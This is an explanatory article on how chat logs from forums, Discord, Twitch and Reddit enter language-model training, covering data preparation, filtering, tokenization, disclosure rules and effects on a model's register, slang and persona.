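# Training Language Models on Online Community Chat Logs: Effects on Style, Slang, Toxicity and Persona

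## What community chat is and where it enters training

Community chat is the text people write to one another online, such as comments under a forum post, messages in a group channel, or live messages during a game stream. A chat log is a stored record of these messages, which may include names, times and reply links. Developers trained language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, on chat logs before either of those products existed. Conversation made up half of the training data for each of two large models from 2022. People write differently on a forum than in an encyclopedia, so the choice of training text affects how a model sounds and possibly how it behaves.

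### From next-token prediction to a chatbot

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a chat log contains the line "anyone know why the stream is lagging". During training the model receives "anyone know why the stream is" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 20% to "down", 5% to "lagging", almost nothing to "purple". The training software compares this guess with the token that really followed and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that "lagging" gets a little more probability next time. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

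p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The formula does not measure truth or courtesy, so if the usual answer to a forum question is a joke, a model that has learned the forum well will give the joke a high probability.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model trains on a very large text collection. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Continued pretraining repeats this process on new text. For example, a developer might train an existing model on several years of messages from one gaming community. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen dataset, often of prompts and good replies. Post-training covers everything that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, including fine-tuning and training on people's ratings. Chat logs can enter at any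 of these stages.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) shows how Google's dialogue model answered the same questions before and after fine-tuning. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the pretrained model answered "Why was it removed?", which reads like a comment under a deleted forum post. The fine-tuned model answered no and gave a reason. When asked about essential oils for a kidney infection, the pretrained model answered "Uranium." and the fine-tuned model told the user to see a doctor.

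Those examples are hand-picked, but the ratings show the same pattern. Crowdworkers judged 88.0% of the largest pretrained model's replies safe, compared with 95.2% for the finished system. Increasing the pretrained model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters had raised the figure only from 84.8% to 88.0%. Part of the later gain came from a filter, since the finished system scored its own candidate replies and dropped the unsafe ones. The ratings therefore don't show how much of the forum style remained in the model without the filter.

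### Register, slang, toxicity and persona

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation, such as the language of a manual, a news report or a forum thread. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from corpus linguistics, where it means "situationally characterized text varieties", and treats discussion forums as one of nine main registers of web text. Slang is narrower than register. It is the informal vocabulary of a particular group, and knowing it marks a person as a member. A forum thread can have a thoroughly conversational register without containing any slang.

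Toxicity is harder to define. Researchers usually use the word to mean a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or threatening. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) warn in *Dolma*, their account of an open training corpus, that no single definition exists, because it changes with the task and with who curates the data. They add that annotators' beliefs affect what they label as toxic, and that existing detection methods have discriminated against minority groups.

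Informality and toxicity are easy to confuse because they often turn up on the same sites. Take one invented message, sent to a teammate after a lost match: "lol u threw that so hard, go again?" It has slang ("threw" means lost a game that was there to be won), no capitals and a texting abbreviation, and between friends it is an invitation to play another round. Now let somebody else comment on the same match in careful prose: "Players from your country lack the intelligence this game requires, and the league should exclude them." The spelling and grammar are perfect and the message is hateful. A filter that removed text for its casual spelling would throw out the first message and keep the second. (The first could of course be unkind too, coming from a stranger who had been mocking the player all evening. Many judgements of toxicity depend on context that a log may not hold.)

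Persona is the consistent character that a model's replies suggest, including its tone, attitudes and conduct. When Google researchers tested an earlier chatbot, Meena, with personality questions, they counted contradictory replies as not making sense. An example was "I don't like movies" after Meena had said that it liked science fiction films.

A language model can take on a persona from its prompt, without training on a particular kind of text. Thoppilan and colleagues gave LaMDA a single opening line in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest, and it went on to answer as the mountain. It even explained that it used so many exclamation points because visitors excited it. Its parameters were the same as in any other conversation. Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) had called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it took on the style and content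 of whatever text came before. So a chatbot that uses slang may have learned the habit in training or may be copying the user. Training must have supplied the ability to do either, but only a learned habit will turn up in a conversation that gives no cue for it.

### The kinds of source

"Social media data" covers places where people write in quite different ways.

| Source | Examples | How people tend to write | What connects the messages |
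|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat | Twitch, IRC | Very short lines, emotes, repetition, reactions to what is happening at that moment | Mostly the order of arrival |
| Group chat | Discord, Telegram | Casual messages among regulars, with running jokes | Order, plus optional reply links |
| Threaded forums | Reddit, 4chan | Anything from a one-line joke to a long explanation, usually in answer to a post | Reply trees on Reddit, quoted post numbers on 4chan |
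| Short public posts | X | Brief, often self-contained, for an audience of strangers | Replies, quotes and reposts |
| Private messages | Direct messages, texts | For one reader or a few, who already know the background | Order |
| Conversations with chatbots | ChatGPT, Grok | Requests, corrections and follow-up questions | Turns that alternate between person and machine |

A line of Twitch chat may react to something on screen that the log does not record. In IRC, an older system of text channels, readers must work out who is answering whom. A Reddit comment usually appears below the post or comment it answers, which is one reason Reddit suits developers who want pairs of messages and replies.

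Some habits are common across the kinds of chat in the table. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes human conversation as informal and noisy, and typed chat as often full of abbreviations and errors. People also switch languages mid-conversation. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) examines 100 passages of mixed English and French from the training data of PaLM, a large Google model. In 10 of them, one or two speakers switched between the languages as they talked, and most of those 10 passages came from social media conversations.

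Chatbot conversations differ from other chat logs because one side is machine output, so training on the whole log means training partly on an earlier model's writing. The human side differs too. People who know they are talking to a machine occasionally say strange things to find its limits, as Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) note about their own tests of Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*.

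### History: the dialogue models of 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups tried to build conversational models by training them directly on conversations. Newer systems have long since replaced those models, but the papers are still useful because they report how much chat was in the training data.

Microsoft's DialoGPT is the earliest of the four described here. Zhang and colleagues took Reddit comment chains from 2005 to 2017 and treated every path from an opening post to a final reply as one conversation. After filtering, they had 147 million conversations totaling 1.8 billion words. They trained some versions from scratch and started others from GPT-2. They call the second approach fine-tuning, though next-token training on this much new text is closer to what is now called continued pretraining.

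Human judges sometimes preferred replies from one version of the model to the real Reddit replies. The researchers guessed that this was because many real replies were erratic or relied on internet memes the judges did not know. The researchers had screened the data with a blocklist of offensive phrases and left out many subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) likely to be offensive. The model still occasionally produced toxic output, so they withheld the code for generating replies.

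Meena followed in 2020. Adiwardana and colleagues trained it only on public social media conversations, 40 billion words cut into 867 million pairs of a context (up to seven earlier messages) and a reply. Crowdworkers then marked whether each of the chatbot's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second mark kept a bot from scoring well by saying "I don't know" to everything. The two marks averaged 79% for the full system, 86% for people and 48% for DialoGPT. Across versions of the model, this average correlated closely with how well they predicted held-out messages. Learning to predict social media replies therefore taught the model to converse, in the narrow sense of giving sensible and specific replies. The test did not measure whether the replies were pleasant, or whether they kept to a consistent character beyond avoiding contradictions.

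With LaMDA, Google moved to a mixture of pretraining data totaling 1.56 trillion words, nearly forty times Meena's. Half was dialogue from public forums, and the rest was web pages, English Wikipedia and documents from programming sites. Thoppilan and colleagues say they chose the proportions to make the model good at dialogue while keeping other abilities such as writing code, and they leave the effect of the proportions on other tasks to future work. The 50% share was a design choice, and nobody reported a LaMDA with 10% or 90% forum dialogue for comparison.

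PaLM, also from 2022, is a surprising example because it was a general-purpose model with 540 billion parameters, not a chatbot. Briakou and colleagues report that its training mixture contained 780 billion tokens: 50% social media conversations (about 390 billion tokens), 27% filtered web pages, 13% books, 5% code, 4% Wikipedia and 1% news. By contrast, Reddit supplies about 3% of the tokens in Dolma, an open corpus from 2024.

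OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, although a common claim is that the company used Reddit comments. Radford and colleagues collected the outbound links, kept those with at least 3 karma (Reddit's count of votes), and downloaded the pages. After they removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, they had slightly over 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes of text. Reddit users' votes thus filtered text that other people had written. One source of the confusion may be DialoGPT, which has the same design as GPT-2 but was trained on Reddit comments.

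### What developers disclose in 2025 and 2026

Figures like PaLM's soon became rare. In 2024, Soldaini and colleagues wrote that the makers of GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 disclosed little or nothing about their training data, in some cases not even its size. PaLM 2 is the direct successor of PaLM, whose training mixture was half social media.

Regulation has since made some information public again. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). Enforcement started on 2 August 2026.

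SpacexAI (formerly xAI), the developer of Grok, gives the clearest statement about training on community text. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists posts on X, which belongs to the same corporate group, among the text used for pretraining. The company excludes X users who have opted out, and may also train on people's conversations with Grok, subject to their settings. The document gives the total amount of text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest bracket on the form, and does not state what share came from X.

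OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is vaguer. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and for OpenAI's own crawling it mentions "community and general-interest sites" without naming any. That wording leaves open whether forum text was included, but the use of Common Crawl makes it likely. Myntti and colleagues used English web text from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, of which a classifier had labelled about 314 billion tokens as interactive discussion and about 404 billion as news. A developer that trains on general web crawls can therefore take in many forum threads without setting out to collect social media.

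OpenAI ticked "No" for training on interactions with the model itself and "Yes" for training on interactions with its other products. It then named ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, as products whose conversations it may use unless the user opts out. Presumably those conversations were with earlier models. Neither OpenAI nor SpacexAI mentions Reddit, Discord, Telegram, Twitch or 4chan in these summaries, and neither says whether its training data includes private messages between people.

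This is typical of the large developers. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by a Dublin research group, listed 80 summaries in early December 2026 and 46 more models that seemed to need a summary but had none. The group grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-5.5 got C+ and D+, Grok 4.5 got C and C, and most of Anthropic's Claude models got C and D+. The Swiss AI Initiative's open model Apertus got A and A+ on the same official form, so developers can give specific answers on it.

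AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Its example was Anthropic, which Reddit sued in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude. The researchers found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains it had scraped.

California has a parallel law, AB 2013, in force since January 2026. It requires less detail. According to LawAI, developers must describe the general sources and characteristics of their data, and may give its size as a range or an estimate. OpenAI responded with a short summary and Anthropic with a more structured document, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). xAI instead challenged the law in court. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case by a policy group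 that supports the law, lists the appeal ruling as expected later in 2026. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, assessors had already given the company 0 for how it notifies users that data from their use of its products goes into training.

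## Turning a chat log into training text

The large developers disclose little about how they prepare community text. Hobbyists often publish their scripts, though, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, documented the steps behind its open corpus Dolma. Both had to make a long series of small decisions, such as which messages to drop and where one conversation ends. Take half a minute of invented chat from a game stream:

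| Line | Time | Speaker | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:14:02 | Mira | is the last boss bugged or am i just bad |
| 2 | 20:14:05 | Kes | both lol |
| 3 | 20:14:09 | Jon | The patch notes are out. |
| 4 | 20:14:11 | Mira | KEKW |
| 5 | 20:14:20 | Kes | dodge left when the lamp goes dark, not when it roars |
| 6 | 20:14:31 | Jon | Did they fix the save bug? |

The six lines contain two conversations. Mira and Kes are talking about the boss, while Jon is following the news of a patch. KEKW is an emote, a small picture that viewers post by typing its name, and it signals laughter. The log doesn't show whether Mira is laughing at Kes's answer or at the patch.

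### Exporting the log

Some information is lost before any cleaning starts. *DiscordGPT* (Dalvi, 2023), a tutorial on simulating a group of friends, exports a Discord channel as a spreadsheet with columns for author, date, message, attachments and reactions, but its script reads only the author and the message. For *uhn-twitch-chat*, the hobbyist DingosGotMyBaby (2022) downloaded the chat from more than 700 recorded streams by the Twitch streamer UberHaxorNova and kept only the message text, with one message per line. After "some scuffed filtering", this left a 300-megabyte file, which was used to train the smallest version of GPT-2. A model trained on such a file can learn what viewers type, but not that two lines came from the same viewer or that forty people typed the same word within a second of each other.

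Discord also lets users request their own data, but the export contains only the messages they sent. If Kes requested one, it would include "both lol" and the advice about the lamp from the log above, but not the question that prompted them. *Fine-tuning an abomination based on myself* (taskylizard, 2025) describes using such an export to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. taskylizard put the messages into the standard format for training assistants, which has one slot for the user and one for the assistant, but doesn't explain what went into the user's slot.

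Exports can also be enormous. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online*, one group used Discord's public API to collect posts from 2015 to 2024 across 3,167 servers. The researchers say they anonymized the messages.

### Removing bots, links and spam

The most explicit cleaning rules among the hobby models come from one built on the chat of the Twitch streamer MOONMOON. Its maker took 632 days of logs, from January 2021 to September 2022, which came to about 3.8 gigabytes of text, and fine-tuned the medium-sized GPT-2 on it. The rules removed:

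- messages from a hand-made list of bots
- messages containing links
- commands, which start with an exclamation mark
- messages longer than 300 characters or shorter than 2
- messages of more than 100 characters in which over 80% are capitals

Most of these rules are sensible, since a bot that posts the same announcement every ten minutes would otherwise be one of the most frequent posters in the data. But the rules also affect the style of the remaining text. The two-character minimum deletes a lone "W" (for "win") or a lone question mark, though both are complete reactions on Twitch. The rule on capitals exempts short messages, so "KEKW" and brief shouting remain.

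The link rule also removes messages that contain no links. Its search pattern looks for characters followed by a full stop and then one to six letters or digits, with no space in between. Web addresses fit this pattern, but so do "wait...what" and "7.5 from me". The rule will therefore remove messages from people who type carelessly around full stops, even though careless typing is part of what a Twitch model is supposed to imitate.

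Text that the cleaning rules miss can appear in the model's output. In *Training an LLM on 150K Discord messages*, a hobbyist's finished bot kept posting numbers because the hobbyist had forgotten to exclude a channel where members counted upwards together. In *Impersonating Gamers With GPT-2*, nccdavid (2022) trained a bot on 45 megabytes of text from a friends' Discord server and seven years of written discussions. The bot once ended a reply with "Live long and be awesome!" and a member answered, "That's a sig." Presumably the line was a signature, which some forum users attach to every post, and the cleaning had missed it.

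Whether to remove repeated messages depends on the model's purpose. Soldaini and colleagues deleted exact duplicates from Dolma's Reddit text, partly to remove copypasta, passages that people repost word for word as a joke. That makes sense for a model meant to learn facts. But in live chat the repetition is a large part of the joke, and a model meant to imitate a Twitch audience would not learn it from deduplicated text.

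### Replacing names

Speaker names let the model link messages from the same person. Dalvi replaced each author's name with a single letter because an unfamiliar username such as "Alice#2027" takes up several tokens, and a real first name may carry associations from pretraining. The model could confuse a friend called Jesus or Muhammad with a famous person of the same name.

The hobbyist with the 150,000 messages instead replaced Discord's numerical user IDs with the names that members called each other. Only the 30 or so people who had each sent more than 300 messages kept a separate identity, and everyone else became "unknown". The model could therefore learn about 30 individual characters, plus one that combined everyone else.

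On Twitch the crowd is often all there is. Differentiable, in *twitch-simulator-filian-neo-125M*, used just two labels, one for the streamer and one for the chat. If one viewer adores the streamer and the next calls her cringe, both messages carry the same label, and the model gets no reason to keep its opinions consistent from one line to the next. (A consistent persona would be a poor imitation of that label anyway.)

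These replacements mostly affect the label in front of a message. Inside the message, Dalvi's script changes only line breaks and double quotation marks, so a friend's name typed mid-sentence stays in the text.

### Separating conversations

Busy channels carry several topics at once, as *DISCO* (2022), a dataset of programmers' Discord conversations, describes on the servers it covers. Someone preparing such a log has to decide which earlier messages a reply belongs with, and the hobby projects approximate this with simple rules. Dalvi starts a new block after every 64 messages. The script for the 150,000 messages starts a new conversation when the channel changes or nobody has written for four hours. A collection of Discord role-play chats is split at the end of each day, because most role-plays are supposed to finish within a day.

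None of these methods would separate Jon from the other two in the invented log, where everything happens within 30 seconds. A model trained on the six lines in order learns that a question about save files is normal after advice about dodging. That is true in a busy channel but unsuitable for a chatbot talking to one person. Dalvi found that the finished model's dialogues were mostly grammatical but made little sense. Mixed-up conversations may be part of the reason, along with GPT-2's small size.

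The next step is to pair each reply with its context. The code printed in *Training an LLM on 150K Discord messages* has two bugs at this step. For each message, the script is meant to store the earlier messages as context and the message itself as the reply to learn. But it uses the same variable name for both, so by the time it saves the reply, the variable holds the last line of the context. An off-by-one error also leaves the message immediately before the reply out of the context.

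For line 6 of the invented log, the code would produce a training example that casts the model as Jon, gives lines 1 to 4 as context, and has "KEKW" as the correct answer. But "KEKW" is Mira's message and already the last line of the context. Nearly every training example would teach the model to repeat the last message in its context. The finished bot did sometimes repeat users' messages exactly. The hobbyist blamed the poor results on the model, which had only 125 million parameters, but if the full script contained the same error, the bot had been trained to repeat messages.

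### Writing turns as text and cutting them to length

A language model receives one continuous sequence of tokens, so the text itself has to show who is speaking and where each turn begins. The simplest way is to write a name and a colon before each message. The model then learns to predict names like any other word, including who tends to speak after whom. Dalvi's model produced new conversations in which the right set of friends took turns.

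Finished assistants usually rely on special tokens, vocabulary entries reserved for marking where a turn begins and ends. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its recent models, describes a test of introducing these tokens earlier, in instruction data added during midtraining. Midtraining is a shorter stage after pretraining that uses more carefully chosen text. With the special tokens included, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The model had started putting the special tokens into its answers, which the scoring program then couldn't read, so most of the loss came from formatting rather than worse mathematics. For the final model, the researchers also removed the template and left a blank line between messages.

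The text must also fit into windows of a fixed length. For the MOONMOON model, each window held up to 512 tokens and ended at a line break where possible, which kept messages whole. Meaningless padding tokens filled the remaining space. Dalvi's script shuffles its 64-message blocks when it sets some aside for testing, then joins them end to end and cuts the result every 256 tokens. A cut can fall in the middle of a word, and a message from October can directly follow one from March with nothing to mark the gap.

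Long contexts cause a different problem. The script for the 150,000 messages writes the instruction, then the conversation so far, then the reply, and limits the whole example to 512 tokens. In a long conversation, the part beyond the limit would be the reply, which is what the model is meant to learn.

### Choosing which tokens count

The loss is the prediction error that training reduces. The software can measure it on every token or only on some. If C is the set of positions that count and |C| is their number, the usual loss is

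L = −(1/|C|) × Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁), summed over the positions t in C

The model still uses tokens outside C as context for later predictions, but it isn't trained to produce them.

Dalvi's script puts every token in C. In the invented log, all 35 words of the messages count, plus the labels, so the model learns to write as all three people. To build a bot that imitates only Kes, a developer would count only lines 2 and 5, which contain 13 of the 35 words. The model would still have "KEKW" in its context and could learn how Kes responds to it, but it would not be trained to write it. Developers commonly fine-tune assistants this way, with the user's messages as context and only the assistant's replies in the loss.

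How often an example appears in training also affects what a model learns. *NanoChat-28M*, a small model by the Hugging Face user Batman55072, generates audience comments for simulated live streams. It learned ordinary chat from millions of real Twitch messages. No public dataset existed for superchats, the longer messages that viewers pay to have noticed, so Batman55072 wrote some by hand and generated others from templates. This produced only about 700 different superchats, so the training program drew them more often. Batman55072 warns that the model's superchats may stay close to these examples, which largely reflect one developer's idea of how paying viewers write.

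Hobbyists have also worked with much less data. Lieb used a little over 25,000 anonymized Discord messages for *human-discord-gpt2*. For *CloudWaddie Mini 2.0*, waddie took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 Discord conversations to give it a human's rhythm and slang. None of these projects trained a second model with one cleaning or formatting rule changed, so their results only suggest what effect each choice had.

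### Three ways to write a Reddit thread

Ai2 did run such a comparison, on Reddit, where reply links remove the guesswork about who is answering whom. A thread is a tree, and text is a line, so somebody has to decide how to flatten it. Soldaini and colleagues tried three formats:

| Format | What becomes one document |
|---|---|
| Single comments | Each opening post and each comment, on its own |
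| Partial threads | A run of comments from one thread, written as a dialogue up to a maximum depth; opening posts stay separate |
| Full threads | The opening post and all its comments, with indentation to show the depth of each reply |

The researchers trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and compared them on a set of benchmarks. Training on single comments gave the best results. The researchers suggest that the artificial formatting needed to join the pieces may harm training, and that threads may bring in undesirable content such as short and repeated comments. The experiment can't separate the effect of the formatting from that of the content, and the researchers left that question to future work.

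The benchmarks mostly tested knowledge of science and common sense. In HellaSwag, for example, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a described situation. None of the benchmarks tested whether the model could hold a conversation. A single comment may be a good source of facts and sentences, but it has lost the connection between a message and its reply, which DialoGPT and Meena were meant to learn. The result is therefore a good reason to use single comments when building a general base model, but it provides little evidence about how to build one that chats.

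Other developers kept part of each thread. For its OPT models, Meta used only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which reduced that dataset by 66%, as Soldaini and colleagues note. The smallest OPT model later became the base for the bot trained on 150,000 Discord messages, so the bot's training included Reddit comments before the Discord messages.

Dolma's Reddit text is also very different from chat, because it includes only longer posts and comments. Soldaini and colleagues removed comments under 500 characters and opening posts under 400, along with comments that had fewer than three votes. They also removed posts that their writers had deleted or marked as adult, posts that moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits. Toxicity filters removed more. The remaining 377 million documents contain 72 billion words, or about 190 words each.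 The six messages in the invented log total about 155 characters, so the length filter would have removed them in any format.

### What happened to Reddit in Dolma 3

Ai2's later models use even less of the original writing. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study that reproduces the composition of OLMo 2's pretraining data, lists seven sources, five of them from a version of Dolma. Reddit is not among the seven.

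The 2025 successor, Dolma 3, has no separate Reddit source in its pretraining mixture either, though the Common Crawl web pages that make up 76.1% of that mixture may well include forum pages. Its midtraining mixture does have a Reddit source, which supplies 5.9 billion of about 100 billion tokens. To create this data, the Olmo 3 team selected subreddits on academic subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite pairs of posts and comments as multiple-choice questions.

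*FlexOlmo* (2025), another Ai2 paper, describes what looks like the same procedure in more detail. The researchers started with the copy of Reddit used for Dolma and narrowed it to 151 subreddits. They instructed the rewriting model not to refer to the original text in its questions. Rewriting a comment this way could preserve its knowledge but was unlikely to preserve the commenter's voice.

In a short trial, the Olmo 3 team compared a mixture of half web text and half flashcards rewritten from Reddit with web text alone. The flashcards raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 55.6 to 58.8, but the GSM8K score fell slightly, from 22.4 to 21.2. Rewriting seems to work as a way of getting facts out of Reddit. A developer who uses it can truthfully list Reddit as a source while training on almost no sentences written by Reddit users.

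### How general web filters delete chat

Forum threads and public chat archives also reach training data as ordinary web pages, which are filtered with rules designed to keep prose. For Dolma's web portion, Soldaini and colleagues used a rule from an earlier corpus, C4, to delete every paragraph that doesn't end in punctuation, counting any text up to a line break as a paragraph. This rule alone improved their test models more than either the full set of C4 rules or the filters from Gopher, a DeepMind model, and combining it with the Gopher filters worked best. The rule marked 22.73% of all characters for removal. Much of the text on web pages is menus, headings and other scraps that aren't useful for training.

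In chat, however, it is normal to leave off the final full stop. Suppose a web page shows the invented log with each message on its own line. The rule would delete lines 1, 2, 4 and 5, leaving only Jon's messages "The patch notes are out." and "Did they fix the save bug?", which are 2 of the 6 messages and 11 of the 35 words. This would remove the only useful advice in the log, along with the joke and the emote, and a model trained on the remaining text would learn to write game chat with capitalized sentences.

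Dalvi's format joins all the messages in the same log into one paragraph, with a letter before each. The rule checks only the end of the paragraph, which is Jon's question mark, so it keeps all six messages, including "KEKW". If the export had stopped one message earlier, the paragraph would have ended in "roars" and the rule would have deleted everything. Whether the slang reaches the model therefore depends on the line breaks, even though the words are the same in both formats.

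Dolma 3's web filters remove documents that are very short, contain too many symbols or too few letters, or repeat themselves heavily. Together with filters for spam, adult sites and languages other than English, they reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. A page of live chat in which two hundred viewers post the same emote has a good chance of being removed for repetition. A later step ranks the surviving pages with a classifier trained partly on explanations from Reddit. The Olmo 3 team doesn't report how much forum text these steps removed, but it's fairly clear that a conversation is more likely to be kept the more it resembles an article.

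### Emotes and usernames as tokens

The remaining messages then go through the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Most tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its set size. Common words end up as single tokens, and rare words are split into several.

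An emote loses its picture, leaving only the typed name. A tokenizer built on general web text will probably break "KEKW" into fragments, and the model must learn from the surrounding messages that together they mean laughter. Batman55072 avoided this for NanoChat-28M by building a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens from the chat itself, so a popular emote can easily have its own token. However, this vocabulary is badly suited to anything except chat.

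A general tokenizer can encode informal writing efficiently. Soldaini and colleagues found that the one they tested needed 1.15 tokens per word for Dolma's forum text and 1.28 for books. But that forum text consists of the long comments that passed their filters. Live chat could need many more tokens per word because it contains emotes and words stretched to varying lengths, such as "LMAOOO".

A username can get its own token even if the model hardly ever sees the name in training. GPT-2's vocabulary has a single token for "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, because the name was frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer. If such a name is rare or absent in the text used to train the model, training barely changes the numbers that represent its token. When a user types the name, the model may respond with garbled or unrelated text.

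In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for under-trained tokens by looking for vocabulary entries whose internal representations resembled those of tokens known to be unused. They then tested these candidates with repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to produce a normal token, and counted a candidate as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. In GPT-2 they confirmed several usernames and pieces of usernames, including "RandomRedditor" and "TheNitrome", a fragment left over from building the longer name "TheNitromeFan".

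"SolidGoldMagikarp" was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2, but it failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models that other developers trained on their own data using GPT-2's tokenizer. GPT-J had 200 confirmed tokens and Phi-2 had 103, compared with 49 and 67 for the two versions of GPT-2 in the study.

A second tokenizer points to the same cause. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer from the same text they used to train the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in that model. Ai2 used the same tokenizer for an early OLMo model with different training data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed 178 there. The names of a community's regulars cause trouble in a tokenizer's vocabulary only when the model then trains on text in which those names rarely appear.

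## Where a model's register and slang come from

Chat logs are usually a small part of a model's training data. In the Dolma dataset, web pages outweigh Reddit by about 28 to 1. A base model trained on such a mix continues in the style of the preceding text, rather than always writing web prose with occasional chat slang.

### How context selects a source

Soldaini and colleagues report the size of each source in Dolma:

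| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 2,479 | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| GitHub code | 411 | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| Reddit | 89 | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Scientific papers | 70 | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 6.0 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 4.3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Let wₖ be the share of source k, and pₖ(x) the probability of text x within that source. The probability of x in the whole collection is then

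p(x) = Σ wₖ pₖ(x), summed over the sources k

This is a mixture of styles rather than an average, because each text comes whole from one source. If a source supplies 3% of the texts, about three texts in every 100 are entirely in its style, and the other 97 are in the styles of other sources.

Now suppose the model already has some opening lines c, such as a user's prompt. The opening is evidence about the source, and Bayes' rule turns the original shares into new ones:

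wₖ(c) = wₖ pₖ(c) / Σ wⱼ pⱼ(c), where the lower sum runs over all sources j

The continuation then follows the new shares:

p(x | c) = Σ wₖ(c) pₖ(x | c)

Reddit's original share is 89 of 3,059 billion tokens, or about 2.9%, which leaves 97.1% for everything else. If the opening lines are 1,000 times likelier on Reddit than in the rest of the collection, Reddit's new share is

(0.029 × 1,000) / (0.029 × 1,000 + 0.971) ≈ 0.97

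An opening that is 1,000 times as likely on Reddit as elsewhere raises Reddit's share from 2.9% to about 97%. A few words can produce a factor that large. If each token of the opening is twice as likely on Reddit as elsewhere, ten tokens give a factor of 1,024. A factor of about 33 brings Reddit's share to 50%, and an opening that is equally likely everywhere leaves it at 2.9%.

The calculation is an idealisation. A language model has one set of parameters that only approximates its training text; it doesn't store a separate distribution for each source and weigh them with Bayes' rule. The starting share is also debatable. Reddit supplies 8.6% of Dolma's documents, which may be the better figure for a prompt that looks like the start of a document, and using it raises the result from 97% to 99%. Some of the web pages are also forum pages, so "Reddit" and "the rest" overlap in style.

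Reddit itself contains many kinds of writing. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, used classifiers to score about 13 million passages from Dolma on 12 features of storytelling. Reddit scored high on personal perspective and conflict and lower on references to particular times, while Wikipedia showed the reverse pattern. But Reddit documents varied slightly more among themselves (standard deviation 1.09) than the whole sample did (1), and Wikipedia documents varied less (0.68). Which kind of Reddit writing a model draws on therefore has to depend on the prompt, and a question about a rental contract shouldn't produce the tone of a football thread. Johnson and colleagues analyzed only the training text and didn't train models on different mixtures to see whether the models' stories would change.

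An experiment with Dolma gives some evidence that smaller sources matter. Soldaini and colleagues trained a small model on each of six corpora and measured how well each model predicted text from Paloma, a collection that gives equal weight to hundreds of kinds of text. The models trained only on web crawls did worse than those trained on Dolma or the Pile, an older corpus assembled from many hand-picked sources. Web pages make up four-fifths of Dolma too, so the remaining fifth probably made much of the difference, although the corpora also differ in how their makers filtered the web pages.

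A source's share of the training data still matters when the prompt gives few clues about what kind of text should follow. It presumably also affects how well a model learns a register, since the model can learn more about forum writing from 89 billion tokens than from 89 million.

### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues changed the register of the training text and kept everything else the same. On each register in their labelled web text they trained a separate model of 1.71 billion parameters, for up to 100 billion tokens. Another model trained on a random sample of the same web text, unsorted. The researchers then gave all the models nine multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the scores. These are some of the results:

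| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsorted web text | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Interactive Discussion (forums) | 43.1% |
| Spoken (interviews, speeches) | 42.2% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The forum model scored more than a point higher than the news model, so edited prose isn't always better training text than forum threads. The opinion model scored higher than both. Reviews and opinion blogs are often as personal as forum posts, which suggests that the forum model didn't score lower than the opinion model because of its personal tone.

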